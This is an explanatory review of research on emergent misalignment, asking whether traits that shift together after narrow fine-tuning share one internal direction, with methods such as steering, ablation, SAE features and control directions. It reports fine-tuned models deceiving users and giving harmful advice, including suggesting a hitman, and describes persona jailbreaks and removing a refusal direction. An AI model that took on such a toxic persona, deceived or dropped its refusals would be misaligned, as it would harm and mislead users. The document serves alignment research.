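# Testing whether one internal direction explains traits that shift together after fine-tuning

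## Two explanations for traits that shift together

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, usually on a few thousand examples of one task. Developers use it to teach a model a specialism such as writing code, but it can also change behaviour they meant to leave alone. Training on one bad habit can shift several of the model's traits, which are tendencies that show over many prompts, such as flattering users or giving harmful advice. Some researchers suspect that a single pattern in the model's internal activity links the traits that shift. Their main test is to add that pattern to the original model, remove it from the fine-tuned one, and compare the effect on each trait with the effect of some other pattern. The rival explanation is that training has damaged the model in many places, and that several scores have worsened together without a shared mechanism.

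### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence comes from models that were fine-tuned on a narrow task and then misbehaved on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, for example, it suggested a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile to human values), compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%.

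Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The headline rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the same group's larger set of 48 questions, fixed in advance, gave a rate of 6%.

Other kinds of bad training data have the same effect as insecure code. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers got it from bad medical advice (one example tells a parent to give vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach), risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 queries in each of eight domains, including health, law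 and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers to the same queries did not.

The change extends beyond bad advice. The insecure-code models were also more likely to deceive than control models. They differed markedly from the controls on Machiavelli, which tests whether a model breaks ethical norms in social decisions, and on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common human falsehoods.

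Betley and colleagues trained control models on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None showed similar misalignment. This rules out the simplest damage explanation, that any 6,000 examples of extra training would break the model. Damage might still explain the misalignment if training on insecure code changes the model more than training on the control data does. The difference between the insecure-code and teaching datasets also may not hold for every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose weights are public, on both datasets. The insecure-code runs gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the teaching runs.

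### Coupling or damage

Trait coupling means that changing one trait changes another through a mechanism they share. Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many harmful behaviours, so training that strengthens one of them would make the model worse wherever that feature is active. Nadaf's inference account gives a reason why a model might contain such a feature. A language model learns from text by many kinds of author, and may form a general representation of what kind of author is writing. Competent but harmful code is evidence about the author. If fine-tuning shifts the representation towards a reckless author, the shift appears on every topic, because the representation is active on every topic.

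Diffuse damage means many small, unrelated changes to a model's representations that worsen several behaviours without a common mechanism. Neural networks are prone to a similar effect called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data can overwrite what they learned earlier. In *Position*, a critique of the evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of emergent misalignment have done too little to rule out diffuse damage. Fine-tuning might weaken general reasoning, or the good behaviour that earlier training instilled, without giving the model any particular character.

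Emergent misalignment does seem to come with some loss of quality. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that induce it. On average, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, though in one by only a tenth of a percentage point. The size of the fall didn't track the rise in misaligned behaviour very well. Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence, 26.5 points, but its misaligned behaviour rose less than half as much as that of Ministral-3-14B, which lost 23.0 points. So a model can be damaged and have coupled traits at the same time, in proportions that vary from model to model.

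Nadaf's alternative to the inference account, accumulation, falls between the two explanations. It holds that fine-tuning moves whatever directions serve the narrow task, and that some of them happen to govern unrelated behaviour too. The breadth is then a by-product of training, as damage would be, but it isn't wholly diffuse, because it arises through parts of the model that the task and the other behaviours share. For Nadaf, the inference and accumulation accounts differ on whether the link exists before fine-tuning starts, whether broad misalignment still develops when training has to proceed without one particular set of directions, and whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics strengthens or dilutes the effect.

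Correlations between trait scores can't distinguish coupling from damage. Suppose someone fine-tunes many models and records the change Δᵢ in each trait i. Under coupling, Δᵢ ≈ aᵢz, where z is how far the shared mechanism has moved in a given model and aᵢ is how strongly trait i depends on it. Under damage, Δᵢ ≈ bᵢd, where d is how much training has disturbed the model overall and bᵢ is how fragile trait i is. The equations have the same form, so whether models differ in z or in d, a model with a large change in one trait will tend to have large changes in the others. The explanations differ in whether one can locate the shared quantity inside the model and set it directly.

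Weak correlations between trait shifts would be more informative than strong ones. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and propose counting how many independent dimensions their shifts span. A count near eight would be hard to explain with one direction, while a count near one would fit a shared direction and general damage about equally well. Most studies report a single misalignment rate, which can't show which traits have shifted. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst attainable rate.

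Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to support any claim about mechanism with interventions. They want researchers to change the suspected cause, check that the behaviour changes with it, and run controls that separate the proposed mechanism from a general loss of ability.

### Residual streams, directions and features

The suspected cause here is a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in question are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector h, a long list of numbers, and each layer computes something from h and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers, and its residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide. The values of these numbers on a particular text are the model's activations.

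Geometrically, h is an arrow in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction is an arrow v of length one in the same space, and it usually mixes many of the 5,120 entries. The dot product h·v (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) measures how far h extends along v. The working hypothesis is that some directions carry meaning, so that a larger h·v for a certain v goes with, for example, more reckless answers. Researchers usually find candidate directions by comparing activations under contrasting conditions.

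A single direction may not be enough to represent a trait, in which case researchers use a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be formed by combining a few directions. Nadaf extracts a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.014 above or below zero. A random direction can therefore serve as a comparison, because it is unlikely to overlap much with a candidate direction.

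Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another way to find directions. An SAE is a separate network trained to approximate each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Leaving out a constant, the approximation is h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dⱼ is the fixed direction of feature j and fⱼ is its strength. On any one token, almost all the strengths are zero. Because so few features are active at once, people can often guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

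Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, then looked for features that activated more strongly after fine-tuning on bad advice. They labelled one of these the "toxic persona" feature. It is the best-known example of a persona feature, which is an SAE feature or direction that appears to represent a kind of character rather than a single behaviour. The label is based on an interpretation of example texts, so it could be wrong even if the feature does affect behaviour.

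### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the dose. Ablation removes the component of the activations that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a component of 5 along v. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0 along v, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. To ablate a subspace, one chooses mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it and subtracts the component of h along each.

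Steering with a negative α and ablation can both weaken a trait, but negative steering subtracts a fixed amount on every token and can push the component below zero, while ablation subtracts exactly the component that is present, which is close to zero on some tokens. Experiments also differ in where they intervene, with Wang and colleagues steering every token at one layer and Nadaf intervening at three. Researchers took the add-and-remove design from earlier work on refusal, in which ablating one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests while their general abilities stayed near baseline.

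### How a judge scores the answers

These experiments produce thousands of free-form answers, so researchers use another language model as a judge. Betley and colleagues have GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment, meaning agreement with human values, and for coherence, meaning whether it makes sense as an answer to the question. Each score is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gives to each. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, an answer counts as misaligned when its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

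The analysis excludes answers that score below the coherence threshold of 50. If 40 of 100 answers are gibberish and 12 of the remaining 60 are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 20%, not 12%. The coherence prompt also instructs the judge to disregard correctness, and a false or cruel answer can score 100, so the threshold filters out little besides confused answers.

Later studies have mostly kept these cut-offs, but some have changed the judge. Nadaf uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues use a stricter grader and sample again when an answer is incoherent. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared reliably. It is more useful to compare a candidate direction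 with a control, using the same judge and the same questions.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that either the candidate direction accounts for all of the coupling between the traits or the traits are not coupled.

| Test | Trait coupling through the candidate direction | Diffuse damage |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to an unaltered model | Several traits shift as α grows, while answers stay coherent | Little shift at low α; answers break down at high α |
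| Remove it from the fine-tuned model | The traits return together towards their original levels | Little change in any trait |
| Add or remove a random direction instead | Far less effect than the candidate | About the same effect as the candidate |
| Measure several traits and general ability | Traits respond together, while unrelated abilities hold up | Traits respond unevenly, or they worsen along with general ability |

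If adding v to an unaltered model makes it reckless and deceptive, then v can produce those traits, but fine-tuning may have produced them another way. If removing v from the fine-tuned model undoes the shifts, then the model's bad behaviour did depend on v. But the model might need v for answers of every kind, in which case removing it could suppress much else along with the bad behaviour, so the experiments also have to measure ordinary abilities.

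Real results will often match neither column exactly. If removing a direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence of damage, because the researchers may have picked the wrong direction or just one of several that together carry the coupling. If removing it undoes a third of the shift, the result fits coupling plus something else, which could be damage or more directions that nobody has found yet. A direction that controls only harmful advice does not explain why deception rose at the same time.

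## Finding a candidate direction

All of these tests need a direction v to add and remove, and how researchers find v limits what the tests can show. They measure activations under two conditions that differ in the trait, then take the difference. They can compare a model's bad responses with its good ones, a fine-tuned model with the original, or the same text read under two descriptions of its author. Any other difference between the conditions also gets into v.

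### Comparing responses with and without the trait

The simplest recipe starts from two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model over each response, records the residual stream at one layer and averages it over the tokens. If μ₊ is the mean of these vectors for responses with the trait and μ₋ the mean for responses without it, the candidate is

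v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where ‖·‖ stands for length, so that v has length one. For example, if μ₊ = (5, 2) and μ₋ = (2, −2), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). Any two responses differ in countless ways, but differences that are equally common in both sets cancel in the means.

The refusal direction comes from a variant that uses prompts. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) defines it as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, both from the same model. For emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues describe how Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a fine-tuned model's activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones and got a vector that made an aligned model misaligned.

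Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025), so that it needs only a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, along with questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both prompts, and a judge discards answers that don't match their prompt. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of remaining answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces persona vectors as a way to apply steering to character traits. They are useful for testing coupling because researchers can easily make a separate direction for each trait and check whether the directions coincide.

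The weakness of this recipe is that v also captures incidental differences between the two sets. Suppose a model's misaligned answers are shorter than its aligned answers and mention weapons more often. Then v will point partly towards brevity and partly towards weapons. Steering along v may still make the model more harmful, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show that v represents only misalignment. Researchers can match the two sets for length and topic, but they can't remove every difference in content, because a trait such as recklessness shows in what an answer recommends.

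### Contamination by the chat template

Formatting can also distort a direction. A chat model receives text inside a template, fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. The base model it was trained from normally receives plain text. If each model is given its usual format, subtracting one model's activations from the other's mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markup.

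Nakamura compared three pairs of base and chat models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with and without a shared template, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. One measure was the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the differences between the two models on harmful prompts. Giving both models the same template cut that number by a factor of 2.0 for Gemma, 2.2 for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama, so formatting accounted for a large part of the apparent complexity of safety training.

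Matching the template did not recover the refusal direction, however. The strongest direction in the differences still had an average cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with it, depending on the model. A shift common to harmful and harmless prompts was drowning out the part specific to harmful ones. Nakamura removed the common shift with a second subtraction:

D(x) = [h_chat(x) − h_base(x)] − average over harmless prompts of [h_chat − h_base]

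Here x is a harmful prompt, and both models use the same template. The cosine between the strongest direction in D and the refusal direction was 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma. Some of this similarity follows from the algebra, because the average of D over harmful prompts equals the unscaled refusal direction minus the same harmful-minus-harmless difference in the base model. The size of the common shift is more useful here, because studies of narrow fine-tuning usually compare two chat models that share a template. Sharing a template removes differences caused by the markup, but not a shift that training produces on every prompt.

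### Ranking features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues found their candidates by comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They trained the SAE on the base version of GPT-4o as it read ordinary pre-training text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. The SAE describes each token with 64 of its 2.1 million features. They then gave the original and fine-tuned chat models 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment, and computed for each feature j

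Δⱼ = (mean fⱼ in the fine-tuned model) − (mean fⱼ in the original model)

The means cover all tokens except those in the system message. Wang and colleagues averaged Δⱼ over nine misaligned models and ranked the features from largest increase to smallest. A feature's number is its rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

They next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of activations in that layer. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and chose for each the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect at that setting, and feature 10 ranked first.

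The increase in a feature's activation was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, and the selection relied mostly on steering. None of the nine features that rose more than feature 10 made the final list, while features 401 and 573 did. A feature can become more active without causing the misalignment, either because the model is now misaligned or because its writing has changed in some incidental way.

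Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 features and kept those that scored highest for misalignment, so the selection itself guaranteed that the listed features would have high scores. Independent evidence has to come from something that played no part in the selection. They repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Feature 10 ranked 58th, and three features related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so all four would still have reached the steering stage. Two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. This check covers only the ranking, because the steering stage still depended on the misalignment score.

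The method also produces several candidates. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm, some directly (sarcastic bad advice, satire in reported speech) and some loosely (understatement, scathing reviews). The ten features' directions are more similar to each other than those of random features, but not identical. Testing feature 10 alone does not show whether the others account for part of the coupling.

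### What feature 10 represents

Feature 10 is the "toxic persona" feature. The label combines two claims: that the feature concerns toxicity, and that it represents a character.

Several pieces of evidence link the feature to toxicity. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In real chat logs, it is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The words most closely aligned with its direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a comically evil villain.

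The main evidence for the claim about character is a comparison of jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without scruples, while others present the request as, for example, historical research or help with a novel. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts, had a model pick out those that describe a transgressive persona in detail, and added 15,000 ordinary instructions. They scored each prompt by the feature's peak activation. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak outscored a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time and a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The feature also tends to peak on words that aren't themselves offensive, which fits a representation of who is speaking better than a detector of offensive words.

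The comparison is inconclusive because prompts that describe a transgressive persona in detail probably contain more transgressive language than other jailbreaks. A feature for nasty text in general might separate the two groups almost as well. Prompts that describe a kind or dull character in equal detail would be a useful control.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the model's prediction error by strengthening this feature, even if nothing else in the model changes. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original GPT-4o towards the feature lowered its prediction error on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice.

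### Reading the same words under two descriptions

Nadaf avoids differences in content by keeping the response fixed. The method, contrastive teacher forcing, uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data, and has four steps:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt that asks for a direct, concise answer and doesn't describe the speaker. This fixes the text.
2. The model reads the question and that answer behind a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, then reads them again behind one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. "Teacher forcing" means that the researcher supplies the answer's tokens and the model doesn't generate them.
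3. For each pair of readings p and each layer ℓ, Nadaf averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens and subtracts: δ(p,ℓ) = h̄⁺(p,ℓ) − h̄⁻(p,ℓ), where + marks the reckless reading and − the cautious one.
4. Nadaf collects these differences for 12 questions and 24 layers, giving 288 vectors per topic, and uses singular value decomposition to find the four perpendicular directions that together capture as much of them as possible. These four directions span the topic's persona subspace.

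An automatic check confirms that the answer's tokens are identical in both readings. Any difference between the reckless and cautious readings of a paragraph about blood pressure must therefore come from the system prompt, because the paragraph's subject, length and tone are the same in both.

The two system prompts could still contaminate the difference, because they contain different words and may differ in length, and traces of "reckless" and "harmful" might persist in the activations over the answer. The difference also shows only that the model encodes the description of the speaker, not that it would act on it. The directions overlap with one that represents the model's normal assistant character, at an average cosine of 0.565 over three layers, so they may partly encode how far the speaker is from a typical assistant.

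### A persona or a writing style

Nadaf's four topics were medicine, finance, sports and code. If the model has a general representation of reckless authors, the four should resemble one another. To compare two four-dimensional subspaces, Nadaf finds the angles between their best-matched directions, θ₁ to θ₄, and averages the squared cosines:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513, 657 times the random average. Overlap across the six pairs of topics ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports, so the subspace for code, the topic of the original emergent-misalignment experiment, overlaps with the others about as much as they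 overlap with each other.

Random subspaces are a very weak comparison, so the factor of 657 is less impressive than it sounds. Nadaf also ran the method with system prompts that contrast writing styles, such as formal and casual or terse and florid, and with prompts that contrast subjects. The style subspaces overlapped across topics at 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did, and the subject subspaces overlapped at 0.455. By the same calculation, these are about 1,025 and 582 times the chance level. Any consistent contrast between system prompts seems to give subspaces that overlap far more than random ones.

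Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code, so a style contrast will look alike across topics whatever the persona contrast does. The higher figure for style therefore doesn't show that the persona subspace is about style. To test whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions, Nadaf combined the four persona subspaces into one eight-dimensional core and the four style subspaces into another, then computed the same kind of overlap between the two cores. The overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The persona core's overlap with the subject core was 0.097. Both figures are below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance for calling the persona core a separate object.

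An overlap of 0.182 is still more than a hundred times the 0.0016 expected by chance for eight dimensions. Persona and style are partly entangled, as one might expect if reckless authors also write somewhat differently from cautious ones. The result also depends on the choice of style contrasts. An earlier version of the experiment used the same formal–casual pair for every topic, which made the style subspaces almost identical and the comparison unfair. Nadaf replaced it with 12 varied pairs to match the variety of the persona prompts. A different set of 12 might capture more of the persona core, particularly if it included registers such as bravado or sarcasm.

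### Why extract the direction before fine-tuning

Taking a direction from an already misaligned model risks circularity, because the direction is built from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model recommend crimes, and researchers subtract its activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. The resulting direction will partly encode talk of crime. Removing it will probably reduce talk of crime and so lower the misalignment score, whether the misalignment came from a shared mechanism or from many separate changes.

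Such a direction also can't show whether the link between traits existed before training, as Nadaf's inference account requires. Fine-tuning might have created it.

A subspace extracted from the original model and fixed in advance avoids both problems, because no misaligned answer has shaped it and later training can't have created it. The prediction that it will control misalignment is also risky, since the subspace might have no effect on the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues' method falls in between. They fixed their SAE directions before fine-tuning on bad advice, but used misaligned models to choose which of the 2.1 million to examine.

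Early extraction doesn't establish that fine-tuning uses the subspace. Language models represent many things, so finding a representation of reckless authors is unsurprising. Early extraction also doesn't show where the subspace came from. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been trained to behave as an assistant, so the subspace could have formed during pre-training or during that later stage. Nadaf did not repeat the extraction on the base model, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

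### The drift that fine-tunes have in common

Methods that compare a model before and after training have another problem, because fine-tuning also moves activations in ways that have little to do with the trained trait. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait. For each copy, they computed the average shift in layer 31 activations from the base model on 50 neutral prompts. This gives 24 directions and 276 pairs.

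All 276 cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Even copies trained on traits that look like opposites had moved in broadly the same direction. The main reason was a common axis, the average of the 24 directions, which accounted for 52% of each direction's norm (its length). Hunter and colleagues describe it as a shared "fine-tuned" drift. They got consistent results at two other layers, but the experiment used an earlier version of their dataset and only one small base model.

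A toy case shows how a common axis can create apparent similarity. Suppose two fine-tunes shift the activations by a = (3, 1, 0) and b = (3, 0, 1), where the first coordinate is the drift that any fine-tuning causes and the other two are specific to the trait. Then a·b = 9, both vectors have length √10, and

cos(a, b) = 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

The two shifts look almost identical. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0, so drift was all they had in common. The drift among the Qwen models was weaker. If two directions each had 52% of their length on a common axis and nothing else in common, their cosine would be about 0.27 (0.52 squared). A higher cosine would require some further similarity, or an unusually large share of drift in those two models.

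Hunter and colleagues had sorted the traits into six groups by how they shifted together in behaviour. After the common axis was removed from the 24 directions, only one group, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. The grouping also predicted that some pairs of traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, would point in opposite directions, but these pairs were no more opposed than random ones. Traits can evidently shift together in behaviour without an obvious counterpart in the average activation shift, at least on neutral prompts at a single layer.

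Some methods of finding a direction are more affected by drift than others. Taking the difference between two sets of responses from the same model largely removes drift, because a shift that affects both sets equally cancels out. The same is true of the difference between two passes of one model over the same text. Drift does not cancel when one model is subtracted from another, so the resulting direction may only encode that a model was fine-tuned. Steering with that direction might disrupt several traits at once, which would be easy to mistake for coupling.

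Researchers can remove the drift from a direction by subtracting the direction's component along the common axis m, as they would in ablation. If the models used to estimate m were all fine-tuned on bad advice, their average shift may contain the persona the researchers are looking for, and subtracting the component along m would remove it. Estimating m from models fine-tuned on harmless data of similar size and format reduces that risk.

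## Control directions and coherence checks

Steering or ablating any direction disturbs a model, and a large enough push will change some answers, some of which may become harmful. Suppose adding v raises the rate of harmful advice by 10 percentage points. That increase means little until researchers have also tested another vector of comparable strength. If the other vector raises the rate by 8 points, only about 2 points of the increase are specific to v.

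The comparison with random directions predates the work on emergent misalignment. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed linguistic properties, such as part of speech, from the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Removing any set of directions destroys some information, so they also removed an equal number of random ones. They concluded that the model relied on a property if removing it hurt word prediction more than removing the random directions did.

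"Comparable strength" can mean several things, and a control rules out only those explanations that apply to it as much as to the candidate.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

The usual control for steering is a random direction of equal norm. The researcher draws a random vector z, with one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, and scales it to length one, r = z/‖z‖. Adding αr then shifts the activations by the same distance as adding αv. If v produces the trait and r doesn't, the length of the added vector can't explain the trait.

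Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model by very different amounts, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match the effect on the model's output. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and apply it to the next-token probabilities before and after steering. For every direction, candidate or control, they adjust the dose c until the average divergence κ on unrelated, neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. For small doses,

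κ ≈ ½c²s

where s is the model's sensitivity along that direction. If s is 4 for the candidate and 1 for a random direction, the random direction needs twice the dose. At equal doses the candidate would disturb the output four times as much, and might win the comparison for that reason alone. The match holds only for the neutral prompts and the first 16 tokens, so it doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on other text.

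The usual control for ablation is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the candidate. This can rule out that removing any subspace of that size would have the same effect. It is a weak control because a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream holds, on average, only 4/5,120 (0.08%) of an activation's squared length, so removing it does almost nothing. A candidate subspace may hold far more, because researchers find it by looking at how activations vary.

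A usage-matched control closes this gap. One can define the usage of a subspace S as

U(S) = (average of ‖h_S‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²)

where h_S is the part of h that lies in S. The control subspace then has the same rank as the candidate and the same U. If a candidate held 3% of the squared length, ablating it would delete nearly 40 times as much as ablating a random subspace, and only a usage-matched control could show whether the sheer amount deleted explains the result. Nadaf names this control but did not run it, and matched the random subspace on rank alone. A good usage-matched control is also harder to build, because it has to carry a lot of the model's activity without carrying the trait.

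### Controls the model already uses

A random direction also lies almost entirely outside the subspace where the model's activations vary most. Luo and colleagues therefore include a control that draws random directions from this dominant subspace, which they define as the span of the top eight principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance). If the candidate beats these draws, its effect comes from more than pushing activations along high-variance directions.

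Random SAE features are a stricter version of the same idea, because many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Steering with them shows whether pushing the model towards any such content would produce the trait. The features should activate about as often and as strongly as the candidate. Wang and colleagues did not choose their 1,000 features at random, so testing a few hundred drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary would better show how unusual the "toxic persona" feature is.

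The sign-randomised control targets the way the candidate was made. Suppose v is the average of n paired differences, dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), where xᵢ⁺ shows the trait and xᵢ⁻ does not. The researcher tosses a coin for each pair and reverses the difference if it comes up tails:

v_sign = (1/n)(ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ), with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1

The control directions use the same texts, layer and averaging as v, but without the consistent labelling. If a candidate beats these controls, its effect depends on which response in each pair showed the trait, not just on the texts it came from. The statistical test assumes that swapping the two members of a pair would make no difference if the labels carried no information.

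### What SteerCheck found

Luo and colleagues compared three of these controls with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They drew 320 directions of each kind, matched them all on KL divergence, and steered the model on 128 test items. They scored each direction by how much it changed the model's preference for one of two fixed answers. The candidate direction changed this preference by 4.23 on average.

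| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that matched or beat the candidate | Standard deviation of cosine with the candidate | Draws with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top-eight subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set a significance level of 0.01 in advance. The average effect was significant at that level when compared with random directions and with the top-eight subspace, but not when compared with the sign-randomised directions (p = 0.016).

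That failure looks like evidence that the direction has little to do with sycophancy, until one looks at the four draws responsible. Their cosines with the candidate were 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93, so the candidate had lost to near-copies of itself. The reason is easiest to see in the extreme case where every pair has the same difference d. Coin tosses can then only produce longer or shorter copies of d, pointing forwards or backwards. In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

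A = rms(dᵢ·v) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A is close to 1 when the individual differences lie mostly along the candidate. So the more consistent the pairs are, which is what a researcher wants, the less independent the control is. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For this direction A was 0.606, against a measured spread of 0.577. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related Qwen series, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

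Luo and colleagues kept the negative verdict. The p-value is still valid if the members of each pair are interchangeable, but the test is poor at distinguishing the candidate from directions that share most of its content. They recommend publishing A and the cosines with any such control, which requires no further model runs. In a later experiment, they assigned exactly eight plus and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs. This cancels anything identical in all the pairs, although the controls could still overlap with the candidate in other ways.

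Showing that a candidate direction has a larger effect than random directions establishes rather little. Random directions moved the score by 1.12 on average, so an arbitrary disturbance of that size would produce about 26% of the candidate's effect. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the candidate had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. So v can have a strong effect even if the relevant direction is some distance from it. This matters for trait coupling because candidate directions often overlap with others that have a different meaning, as Nadaf's persona directions do with the assistant direction.

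Reversing the candidate direction is an easy extra check. Here the reversed direction moved the score by −3.90, almost as far as the original moved it the other way. General damage to the model should not depend on the sign like this, so the direction does carry something related to the score.

Besides comparing averages, the full SteerCheck test required the items that responded worst to do better than they did under the controls, as measured by the seventh-lowest change among the 128. That change was −1.5, and it failed against all three controls. The failure is hard to interpret because Luo and colleagues had not established how often a real effect would pass this part. They did find that a direction for continuing English text in French passed the whole test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though a small departure from the assumption about interchangeable pairs would undo either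 pass.

The cosine analysis came after the main results were known, and the evidence linking cosine to effect comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model. The formula for A is general enough that I expect overlap in other sign-randomised controls, but the 73% figure could be very different elsewhere.

### Why one random direction is not enough

Random directions differ in their effects, so using only one as a control can be misleading. In the SteerCheck experiment, one in twenty random directions moved the score by more than 2.35, over twice the average for random directions. Using one of those as the only control would make the candidate's effect look too small, and using an unusually weak one would make it look too large.

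If B control directions are drawn and k of them match or beat the candidate, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

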